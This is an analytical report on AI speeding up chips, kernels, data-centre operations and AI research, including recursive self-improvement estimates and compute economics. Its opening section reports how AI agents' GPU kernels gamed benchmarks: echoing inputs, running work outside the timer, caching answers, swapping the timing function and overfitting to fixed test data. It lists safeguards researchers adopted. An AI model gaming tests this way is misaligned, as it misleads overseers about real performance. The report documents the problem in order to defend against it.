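Researchers have responded with a range of safeguards:

| How the kernel cheats | Why the test misses it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Returns its input unchanged | All test numbers are positive | Hidden tests with negative, larger and smaller numbers |
| Writes almost none of its output | The permitted error is larger than the correct answers | Measure errors relative to the answers, and check how much the kernel wrote |
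| Moves work to a second stream | The timer covers only the main stream | Ban extra streams, or wait for all work to finish before stopping the clock |
| Saves an answer and returns it in later runs | Every timed run uses the same data | Change the data and its location in memory |
| Replaces the timing function | The kernel can alter the test program | Check that the timing function is unchanged |

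Sakana's researchers also replaced their original paper with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They introduced a benchmark with more varied tests and used language models to screen out faulty kernels. At Nvidia, Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions as attempts to game the test.

Another check is to compare a kernel's measured speed with the hardware's physical limit, because any result that beats the limit must be wrong. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* includes guidance on ruling out such results. Agarwal and colleagues caught the 283-fold speed-up with this check. But they also had a false speed-up of 1.74 times, which was physically plausible, and for two days they believed it was their best result.

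Chun's agents also suggested shortcuts, including kernels that relied on particular values in the competition's fixed test data and would have failed on other inputs. Chun accepted these at first, to see how far they could raise the score, but later banned them and left them out of the results. Most of these problems didn't arise with AlphaEvolve's tile sizes and scheduling formula, which could only affect which valid option was used, so a bad choice would have slowed the work without making the results incorrect.

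A kernel that passes its tests without cheating can still fail outside them. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes a safety checker that rejected a kernel with a 6.4-fold speed-up because one of the kernel's counters would overflow on extremely large inputs. In their November 2026 survey, *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, Shen, Huang and Dong write more generally that a good test score is only a proxy for good performance in use. They do not think the evidence shows that language models can replace infrastructure specialists. Most of the research they review covers a single stage, such as writing kernels, and hardly any deals with loading training data or saving the state of a long training run.

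### Days for a kernel, years for a chip

Kernels improve quickly because the hardware to test them on already exists. An agent can write a kernel, time it and try again many times in a day. Engineers can go back to the old version if the new one causes problems. A chip designer has to wait months for the factory to make the chip, and fixing a mistake can mean another tape-out.

People have generally been much slower than agents at this work. According to *Kevin* (2025), an efficient version of FlashAttention for Nvidia's Hopper GPU came two years after the chip's release. Until then, Hopper's owners could not use its full speed. If agents can reduce that delay to weeks, every new chip becomes fully useful sooner, even if AI had no part in its design.

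Kernel improvements also have a limit. Chun estimates that the three RNGD kernels could become at most 11 to 25% faster before the time needed to move the weights prevented further gains. After that, more speed would require a smaller model or a faster chip, and a new chip needs new kernels.

Writing a faster kernel also takes much less time than using it to produce better AI. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day, and AlphaEvolve benefits only once Google has trained a better Gemini. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said each round of improvement took months.

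## AI in the running of data centres

AI helps data centre operators manage electricity and cooling and keep chips steadily supplied with work. The best-known result is a 40% cut in the energy that a Google site used for cooling, but at a very efficient site the same cut would save less than 2% of total power. Software that lets a data centre use less power when the grid is short of electricity could be worth much more, because it might allow new sites to connect sooner. Such software met its targets in two detailed trials, but both ran on small clusters.

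### Where the electricity goes

Most of the electricity in an efficient data centre goes to the computing equipment, which includes accelerators, other processors, memory and network switches. The rest is overhead. Fans, pumps and chillers use some of it to remove heat, and transformers and backup batteries lose some on the way to the chips. Operators measure overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE):

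PUE = total power ÷ computing power

A site with a PUE of 1.12 draws 1.12 megawatts for every megawatt its computers use, and a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. According to Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, the company's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025, compared with 1.54 in a global survey by the Uptime Institute.

PUE measures the efficiency of the building and does not account for how well the chips use their power. If better kernels cut the chips' power from 100 megawatts to 80 while the overhead stays at 12, the site uses 18% less electricity, but its PUE gets worse, rising from 1.12 to 1.15.

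### How AI controls cooling

Air or liquid carries heat from the chips to water, which chillers or cooling towers cool. Conventional controllers adjust each device by fixed rules, usually with a generous safety margin. But the best setting for one device depends on the settings of the others. Colder water, for example, lets the fans run slower but takes more energy to produce.

An early version of Google's AI recommended spreading the cooling load over more equipment, and the company's operators learned to do the same. This can save power. For example, a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed for a quarter of the power.

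*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that changes the settings itself. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system rules out combinations that break a safety limit or whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, then picks the one with the lowest expected energy use. A separate control system at the site checks that choice against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and the site then goes back to fixed rules.

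Training a program to control cooling is risky because a bad experiment could overheat the servers. Lu, Ryu and colleagues report in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (2018) that a program at Google learned to regulate a live server floor safely within a few hours. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a program trained in a physics simulation of the building, which can include weather the site has never had. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained only on past records at a commercial data centre in China.

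### What a 40% cut in cooling energy saves

The 40% figure comes from *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016). In that first version, the AI only made recommendations. Google tested it at a live site by turning the recommendations on and off, and the PUE dropped when they were on and rose again when they were off. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but Google published only a graph of one typical day. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

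Evans and Gao also give the saving as 15% of all overhead, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of it. At that share, a site with 100 megawatts of computing and a PUE of 1.12 would have 12 megawatts of overhead, with about 4.5 going to cooling. Cutting the cooling by 40% would save 1.8 megawatts and lower the site's total from 112 megawatts to 110.2, or by 1.6%. If electricity is the constraint, the operator could use the saving to run 1.6% more chips.

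| PUE before the change | Total power saved by cutting overhead 15% | Total power saved by removing all overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 1.12 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 1.54 | 5.3% | 35% |

In *The Great Green AI Hoax Machine*, Khoo (2026) cites a Google claim that AI has made data centres 15% more efficient. If that claim is based on the 2016 result, the 15% was a cut in overhead, not in total energy. Khoo also reports on an analysis of more than 150 corporate claims about AI and energy, barely a quarter of which cited an academic paper.

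Gamble and Gao report that with the autonomous version, the energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below nine months later. They use a twelve-month average, which should even out seasonal differences, but changes in equipment or computing load could still explain part of the improvement.

### Later cooling trials

Zhan and colleagues ran a more careful test in 2024, in which their AI controlled the units that blow cold air into two server rooms. They compared two days of ordinary control in May with the following three days under AI, choosing hours when the servers were similarly busy. Under AI, the units used 14 to 18% less energy relative to the servers' energy use. In one room they also ran the AI for 14 days and the old controllers for another 14, and the AI did better at every level of server load. Their highest figures, 20 and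 21%, are less certain because they come from comparing autumn runs with ordinary control in May.

In these rooms, the air units used 4 to 6% as much energy as the servers, so the savings were 0.6 to 1.2% of server energy. The saving for the whole site may be smaller, because the AI tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly further. This could have shifted some of the cooling work to the chillers, and the trial did not count their energy.

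Other results are similar in size. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane at two commercial facilities. In a pilot that began in 2021, Meta cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% in one data-centre region. By 2024 it was extending the system to its other existing sites.

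Most of those sites cool their servers with outside air. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says that most of its newest AI data centres use liquid that circulates through the servers in a sealed loop. The same kind of AI could control pumps and heat exchangers, but it may not repeat the savings achieved by controlling fans. More generally, the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from working sites, and that researchers who publish accurate forecasts rarely measure how much energy those forecasts save.

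Unlike better chips, better cooling has a hard limit, because PUE cannot fall below 1. Google's PUE is 1.09, so it could save at most 8% of its data centres' power by removing overhead. Its electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. Growth at that rate would cancel the saving in just over three months.

### Placing jobs on machines

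A scheduler decides where and when each job runs. The survey by Shen and colleagues includes only one result of this kind that is in production, AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. They also describe SchedMate, which uses language models to read a job's code, its logs and the records of earlier jobs, and estimate how long the job will take. On a real cluster, SchedMate cut the average time from submitting a job to finishing it by 19%.

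A data centre can finish jobs sooner on average without doing more computing. Suppose a machine has a ten-hour job and a one-hour job waiting. If it runs the long one first, they finish after 10 and 11 hours, an average of 10.5. If it runs the short one first, they finish after 1 and 11 hours, an average of 6. The average falls by 43%, but the machine does the same work in the same 11 hours. Researchers still benefit, because they get the results of small experiments sooner.

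AI can also decide how to divide one training job among many chips. Shen and colleagues report that OptiCo, a group of language-model agents, beat the best expert configurations by an average of 1.8%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it spent 26 cents on language models to find a setup that would save about 1,280 of some 67,000 GPU-hours in a trillion-token training run. But a language model is not always the best tool for this. In another study, an agent that had to rely on a rough performance model found a projected gain of 2.3%, while a plain search through 530 configurations found 8.6%.

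### Handling failures in long training runs

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so one faulty machine can hold up all the others. Engineers have to find the fault and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. Suppose a run fails after every 10 hours of work, loses half an hour of progress, and then stands idle for an hour before it restarts. Useful progress takes up 9.5 of every 11 hours, or 86% of the time. If AI cut the idle time to 15 minutes, the share would rise to 93%, which is like having 7% more chips.

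That would be a much bigger gain than the cooling savings, but there is little evidence for it. Shen and colleagues describe TSGuard, which draws on engineers' records of past incidents and has diagnosed real failures of AI jobs in production. They found no test of whether language models can then fix the fault, and no work that uses language models to deal with machines that fall behind.

### Using less power when the grid is short

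Grid planners usually assume that a data centre will need its full power even in the few hours a year when demand on the grid peaks. If the grid cannot supply that much, the operator has to wait for upgrades. An operator that can reliably cut its demand in those hours might not have to wait. Google already adjusts its data centres' demand, when possible, to help grids at peak times. AI training suits this arrangement because engineers can slow it down or pause it at a checkpoint, whereas a chatbot's users expect an answer immediately.

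Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested whether software from the start-up Emerald AI could cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia GPUs in Phoenix, Arizona. The target was 25% below the cluster's average for three hours on two days of high electricity demand. The team allowed some jobs no slowdown and others a slowdown of up to 10, 25 or 50%. The software predicted how each job would respond to less power, then lowered the chips' power limits, paused jobs or moved them to fewer chips. It met the power target and kept every job within its limit on both days and in all 33 experiments of the trial.

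The team had measured how each job behaved before the tests began, which made the task easier. A second trial, in London, removed that advantage by withholding the start and finish times of jobs from the software. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial, in which a cluster of 96 GPUs ran for five days while the grid company National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent it 22 requests to change its power use, some without warning. One request imitated the surge when British television viewers switch on their kettles during a football match, and another imitated a power loss after a lightning strike in 2019. The requests contained more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met all of them. In the lightning test, it cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. High-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed, while others had to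 wait.

Operators can also move work to another region. During a winter peak in Virginia, Williams and colleagues sent 10% of a cluster's live inference traffic to Illinois.

Flexible power use could matter more than cooling because it could let a data centre connect to the grid at a higher capacity. Suppose a new site needs 100 megawatts, but the grid can supply only 75 during the 200 busiest hours of the year. An inflexible site would have to connect at 75 megawatts or wait. A flexible one could connect at 100 and cut its use by 25 megawatts during those 200 hours, losing 0.6% of its annual electricity. It would still get about a third more electricity than the 75-megawatt site. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that cuts of roughly this size could make room for up to 100 gigawatts of new data centres in the United States without extensive new power plants or lines.

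The trials do not show that grid companies will offer such terms. Emerald AI sells the software, and its staff led both studies. The London cluster drew 130 kilowatts, and a gigawatt site would draw more than 7,000 times as much. In June 2026, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that data centres and utilities were still looking for common operating rules. That September, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) announced that the three companies had formed an alliance to promote flexible sites.

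Emerald AI's software is also not yet an example of language models improving the machines they run on. It relies on predictions of how much power each job needs, and Shen and colleagues found no work that uses language models to limit the power AI jobs draw.

### Planning and building new sites

There is less evidence that AI helps to design or build data centres. In 2024 Meta said it planned to use its cooling simulator and AI while designing new sites, but gave no estimate of the benefit. EPRI (2026) lists a data centre under construction in Manassas, Virginia, as one of nine demonstration projects. Its developers are including flexible power use from the start, and the project will test the idea at commercial scale.

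Flexibility may spare some sites the wait for a new transmission line, but even a flexible site needs a grid connection, transformers, permits and enough electricians and other workers to build it. Williams and colleagues point out that grids often take years or decades to expand, while AI companies plan new software and chips in months. Better cooling and scheduling do even less than flexibility to speed up construction, since they only help once a site is running.

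## How far better hardware speeds up further AI progress

AI has made individual circuits 10 to 15% smaller, cut Gemini's training time by 1% and reduced the power that data centres use for cooling. These gains form a loop only if the extra computing power produces better AI, which then finds further gains. Past data on chip research suggest that such a loop, if fully automated, would speed up with each cycle. People still do much of the work, and a new chip takes years to reach a data centre. The best-documented recent acceleration, at the AI developer Anthropic in 2026, probably came mostly from AI's help with software research.

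### When a loop speeds up

Faster chips can run more AI researchers, who can then improve the chips again. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. Which effect wins depends on the returns to research, the number of times output doubles when research effort doubles. If the returns are r, then

output = effort^r

Here output could be a chip's performance, and effort is all the research done so far.

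Suppose AI does all the research on the chips it runs on, and chips that are twice as fast do twice as much research in a year. Suppose also that chip speed doubles r times whenever the total research done so far doubles, where r is the returns to research. The AI takes 12 months to double the total, then moves to the improved chips. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research, but the AI now works 2^r times as fast. If r is 2, it works four times as fast and finishes in six months. If r is 0.5, it works 1.4 times as fast and takes 17 months.

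| Returns to research | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Chip performance after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 2.8 times the original |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 8 times |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 64 times |

If the returns are above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles output. Output supplies the next round's effort, so each round is shorter than the last. If the returns are below 1, the chips keep improving, but each round takes longer. With returns of 2, all the rounds together take no more than two years, so the formula implies infinitely fast chips by then. Real chips would reach physical limits first, and factories need time to make each generation.

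In reality, AI does only part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) derives a condition under which the loop can still keep accelerating without outside help. The percentage increase in research effort from a 1% improvement in the technology, multiplied by the returns to research, must be above 1. The paper applies this condition to algorithms, but the same reasoning works for chips. With returns of 5, for example, chips that are 10% faster would have to raise total research effort by more than 2%. Faster chips now give engineers quicker simulations and cheaper AI assistants, which may or may not raise research effort that much.

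### Three loops with different delays

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate how likely different loops are to accelerate, and how far they could go:

| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on AI models and training | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillion-fold |
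| Chip technology | All research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | 65% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | All work to build and run chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

The chances are rough estimates for a case where AI has already taken over all the work in the loop, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The last column is in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power.

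The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Chip production is the most likely because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so its returns should be about 1 even if the robots never improve. For software, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is too close to 1 to be sure that progress would accelerate. They expect AI to take over software research first because AI companies can record their own researchers' work and train models on it, whereas chip specialists at other companies often pass on their knowledge in person.

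Faster kernels belong to the software loop in this scheme because they get more out of existing chips. The circuit changes in Jalapeño and AMD's processors belong to the chip technology loop but are only a small part of it. The full loop would also include TSMC's manufacturing processes and the machines that ASML, a Dutch company, builds to print circuits on silicon. A factory can often start making a new chip design without delay, but an improved printing machine has to be built and installed first.

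### Where the figure of five doublings comes from

Acceleration in chip technology is plausible because its past returns look high. Forethought puts them at about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research and development. Data on transistor counts give almost the same result. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their data run from 1971 to 2014:

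- **Output.** One doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21.5 doublings.
- **Effort.** An 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings, because 2^4.2 is roughly 18.
- **Returns.** 21.5 ÷ 4.2 is about 5.1.

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. This gives the research effort in each year rather than the cumulative total, but the two grow at the same rate if effort grows steadily.

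The estimate depends on whose research is counted. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues report that research effort grew 8-fold by their narrowest measure of the industry and 26-fold by a broader one, which implies returns of 7.2 and 4.6. Intel's own research grew 347-fold, which would imply 2.5. But Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and benefited from everyone else's, so its figure is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

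All these figures are well above 1, but they may be too high for a loop in which AI does only chip research. Bloom and colleagues point out that a discovery in another field, such as materials science, makes chip researchers look more productive. An AI that worked only on chips would still depend on such discoveries. Transistor counts are also an imperfect measure of useful computing, because a chip with twice as many transistors may still be limited by how fast memory supplies data.

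### Why the same data support pessimism

Bloom and colleagues concluded from these numbers that density kept doubling on schedule only because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by 6.8% a year.

The 18-fold increase over 21.5 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the industry had stopped adding researchers, successive doublings would have taken 24, 27 and 31 months. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that chip progress cannot accelerate without an additional feedback loop.

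AI could create a feedback loop in which better chips speed up the development of the next ones. Suppose chips that are twice as dense can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling requires 14% more work than the last but has 100% more workers, so successive doublings take 24, 14 and 8 months. The pessimistic calculation uses the same 14% but holds the workforce constant, while this optimistic one lets it grow with the chips. The pessimistic calculation fits the past better, because for most of the period covered by the data, faster chips helped human researchers without replacing them.

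A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* also objects to the claim that ideas are getting "harder" to find. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times the original density. Needing a team 25 times as large to achieve that gain does not clearly mean that ideas have become harder to find.

### Experiments, limits and one-off gains

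Past returns came from research that included physical experiments, which AI cannot speed up as easily as design. A test wafer still takes months to pass through a factory. Forethought accepts that more thinking without more laboratories would produce fewer than five doublings, but expects more than one. If doubling only the thinking achieved a quarter of what doubling everything does, it would produce about 1.25 doublings, still above the threshold of one.

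The margin could shrink as AI speeds up thinking. Suppose a project spends half its time on design and half on experiments. If AI makes the design instantaneous, the project takes half as long, and further improvements in AI's design skills do not shorten it. AI could still help by choosing better experiments or replacing some with simulations, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to eventually shorten the delays themselves. The projects at OpenAI, AMD, Nvidia and Google have so far dealt with design, not manufacturing.

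The objection that easy gains run out is weaker for chips as a whole than for a single circuit or kernel, which can reach its limit much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency, which can at most double in speed. For chips as a whole, the estimate of about five doublings already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because this was happening throughout the period in the data. The estimate does not account for hard limits. Forethought estimates that current chip technology could improve about 100-fold, and that chips could improve about a million-fold before they approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At one doubling every two years, the 100-fold improvement would take 13 years.

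The strongest objection to the current evidence is that it shows one-off gains rather than a faster rate of improvement. OpenAI's best result on AMD's GPU designs was a 14% improvement. If chips normally double in performance every two years, that equals four to five months of progress, after which chips improve at the old rate. An improvement of about 4% across a whole chip, closer to the earlier estimate for Jalapeño, would equal about six weeks.

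If AI found an extra 14% improvement in every two-year hardware generation, annual growth would rise from 41% to about 51% and stay there. For the growth rate to keep rising, AI would have to find larger gains each time, such as 14%, then 20%, then 30%. OpenAI's newer models beat its older ones at redesigning two small processors, but this was a single test, and the older models had not used up the improvements available in those designs.

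### What halving the design time achieves

AI could also speed up the loop by shortening the time between chips. Suppose a company takes 18 months to design a chip and another 13 to manufacture, test and deploy the first units, for a total of 31 months. These figures are illustrative, though OpenAI's 16 months from starting a design to tape-out suggest that the design time is realistic. If AI halves the design time, the cycle takes 9 + 13 = 22 months, so the company completes cycles 31 ÷ 22 ≈ 1.4 times as fast.

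| Design time | Whole cycle | Speed compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 31 months | 1.0 |
| 9 months | 22 months | 1.4 |
| 4.5 months | 17.5 months | 1.8 |
| 1.8 months | 14.8 months | 2.1 |
| None | 13 months | 2.4 |

The calculation follows the same logic as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a faster kernel can speed up a training run. If each hardware generation doubles performance, halving the design time saves nine months and raises annual performance growth from 31% to 46%. Saving nine months in manufacturing and installation instead would have the same effect.

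Chip companies usually start on the next chip before the last one ships, so they can launch chips more often than every 31 months. This overlap helps the feedback loop less, because the AI that designs the next chip must have benefited from the last one, and training a better model takes time. Including three months of training, the cycle falls from 34 months to 25, a speed-up of slightly less than 1.4 times.

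Manufacturing delays limit how often better chips can be produced, but AI can keep improving the next design while a factory makes the current one. A developer with very capable AI might therefore produce much better chips at the usual intervals, instead of slightly better ones more often.

New chips also take time to replace old ones. If a developer swaps a third of its chips for ones that are 40% faster, its total computing power rises by only 13%.

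### The software loop at Anthropic

AI can speed up software research without waiting for new chips to be manufactured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so these results do not mean that Anthropic trains its own models 52 times as fast. People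 were still better than Claude at choosing which problems to work on.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out whether this help had affected the company's overall progress. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

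METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, which is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Zinner (2026) reports in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that one Anthropic employee thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress.

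The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The lower figure may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. However, METR's estimate could be too low if AI has recently taken over more of the research.

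Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### A faster pace or a compounding loop

A doubling in speed could be the start of a compounding loop or the one-time effect of a much better tool. Zinner points out that a better tool would also produce a steady, faster pace. Only a pace that keeps rising would show compounding. METR did not see clear evidence of this in the index, but said that some of the evidence Anthropic had removed made it more plausible.

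New techniques can also change the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Scores for these models rose two to three times as fast as those for other models.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues had reached a more cautious conclusion in September. They calculated that a one-point rise in a similar index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They roughly estimated the actual effect since the launch of coding agents at 9%, though they thought it was increasing.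 The estimate predates METR's assessment and relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were correct for individuals, it would not apply to the company as a whole, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast.

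### How much of the acceleration comes from hardware

METR's findings make it unlikely that AI-designed hardware contributed much to Anthropic's acceleration. The main effect of better chips would have been faster growth in training compute, which METR ruled out. Better chips could still have made it cheaper to run AI agents and experiments, which METR's statement about training does not cover.

The timing also makes it unlikely that AI-designed circuits contributed much. AMD had only recently sent a chip with OpenAI's changes for manufacturing, and Jalapeño was not yet in volume production. The TPUs known to contain AlphaChip's layouts were sent for manufacturing between 2020 and 2022, too early to explain a change in late 2025. Kernels and scheduling could have helped sooner, but their documented effects are small. At Google, AlphaEvolve saved 1% of Gemini's training time and recovered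 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Together, these gains equal about five days of growth in computing power if it grows 3.3-fold a year, an estimate for AI chips cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

Hardware still matters to AI progress. Continued growth in training compute helped sustain the original pace, but METR found that this growth had not sped up enough to explain the faster progress. Most of the growth in computing power also comes from ordinary chip development and higher spending, not from AI's work on chips.

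Even a software loop too weak to accelerate by itself can make a hardware gain larger. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop has 9 ÷ 15, or 60%, of the strength it would need. Suppose better chips give a developer 4% more training compute. The resulting models would help researchers find software improvements worth another 2.4%, which would lead to a further 1.4%, and so on, for a total of about 10%, though this could take years. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Forethought assumes from recent trends, the 10% is worth about two weeks of progress.

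Hardware could matter more as AI takes over more of the research, because a developer with plenty of AI researchers may run short of computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. METR saw no evidence that Anthropic would face a serious shortage of computing power over the next 12 months, but was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic lists the pace of chip manufacturing and the expansion of the electricity grid among the things that could eventually limit progress.

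Developers can use the revenue from better models to buy more of the existing chips and improve their models further, without waiting for AI to design better chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop, which resembles the flywheel OpenAI describes, is already running at AI companies.

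## What cheaper and faster computing is worth to an AI developer

Cheaper computing can be worth billions of dollars to an AI developer, even leaving competition aside. On a one-gigawatt site, 10% more work per watt is worth roughly $1 billion a year if the developer can use or sell the extra work. Otherwise, the developer saves little besides electricity. Most of this value would exist even if people alone had designed the chips.

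### OpenAI's cycle, link by link

Each link in the flywheel that OpenAI describes depends on a condition:

1. Better infrastructure makes computing more efficient. The gain has to show up in everyday use, and the chips have to arrive in large numbers. OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, according to Axios.
2. More efficient computing leads to better models. The developer has to put the savings into research, training or larger models, and not only into lower prices.
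3. Better models bring in customers and revenue. Customers have to notice the improvement and be willing to pay for it.
4. Revenue pays for the next infrastructure. The developer has to earn more than it spends on serving customers, or find investors to cover the difference.

Anthropic's figures support the link between better models and revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, citing the company's prospectus, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Some of those customers would presumably have kept paying for the older models without new ones, so the new models did not create all of that revenue.

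Without a chip of its own, Anthropic has also increased its revenue faster than its computing costs. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 382% more than a year earlier. These growth rates imply that each dollar spent on computing brought in about 67 cents of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.71 a year later.

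A developer's spending on compute depends less on its current revenue than OpenAI's account suggests, because it can borrow against future revenue. When Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided for the project, much of it partly guaranteed by Google or Broadcom.

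### What a gigawatt costs

In October 2025 a one-gigawatt data centre cost roughly $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips at Nvidia's prices, according to McKay's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein thought such figures were too high and estimated $35 billion in total.

Newer estimates fall within the same range. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion per gigawatt for a site with Nvidia's GB200 systems. The server maker Foxconn estimates up to $47 billion for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. In October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, again said $50 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. The price of a gigawatt has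 therefore not clearly changed, but a gigawatt of newer chips does more computing.

### The value of 10% more work per watt

Suppose a developer's site can draw at most one gigawatt. If new chips cost the same and do 10% more work per watt, the site can do as much work as 1.1 gigawatts of older chips. To match that with older chips, the developer would have to build another 100 megawatts of capacity for about $5 billion and find a grid connection for it.

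The yearly value depends on how we price the work. Spreading $35 billion of chips over five years gives $7 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates the full cost of owning and running a site at $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. Renting a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion a year, according to an estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Huang says a gigawatt can bring in $40 billion a year.

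| Basis for the value | Value of a year's work | 10% more work, per year | Three more months of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the chips over five years | $7 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Full cost of ownership | $8.5 billion | $0.85 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Rent | $10 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Huang's revenue figure | $40 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion |

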